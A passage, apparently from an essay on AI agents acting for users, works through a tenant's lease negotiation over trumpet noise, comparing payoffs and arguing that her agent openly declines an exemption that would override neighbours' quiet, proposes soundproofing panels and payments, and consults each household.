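| The same, with $5 paid to each household | +15 | 0 | +15 | +15 |

Maya likes the plain exemption best. Her goodwill is real but too weak to protect anyone, because she would prefer the panels only if she counted a neighbour's dollar at more than 25 cents. She wants the neighbours to have the quiet they want, so her goodwill isn't paternalistic. The agent therefore can't solve the problem by correcting her views or asking her more questions.

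The missing condition is a floor, which the house rules already supply. The landlord shouldn't trade away the neighbours' quiet evenings without asking them, and a promise to be considerate later wouldn't replace the rule. Other tenants may also have agents, and if all five households won the same exemption, each would gain $60 from its own noise and lose $120 from everyone else's.

The agent should decline to negotiate the plain exemption and should tell Maya so, instead of pretending the landlord refused. It should propose the panels and the $5 payments, and write both into the lease so that they don't depend on whether she is still willing in a year. Because the panels will stay in the flat, it should also ask the landlord to pay half of their $25 monthly cost. If the landlord agrees, Maya ends up $27.50 ahead. The agent can bargain over the rent as hard as she likes, as long as it is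 honest, because the landlord is free to say no.

Before anyone signs, the agent asks each household whether it accepts. The offer should be fixed, so nobody gains by exaggerating how much they hate the trumpet. One neighbour might start work at four in the morning and refuse at any price, in which case Maya takes the ordinary lease and practises before 9.
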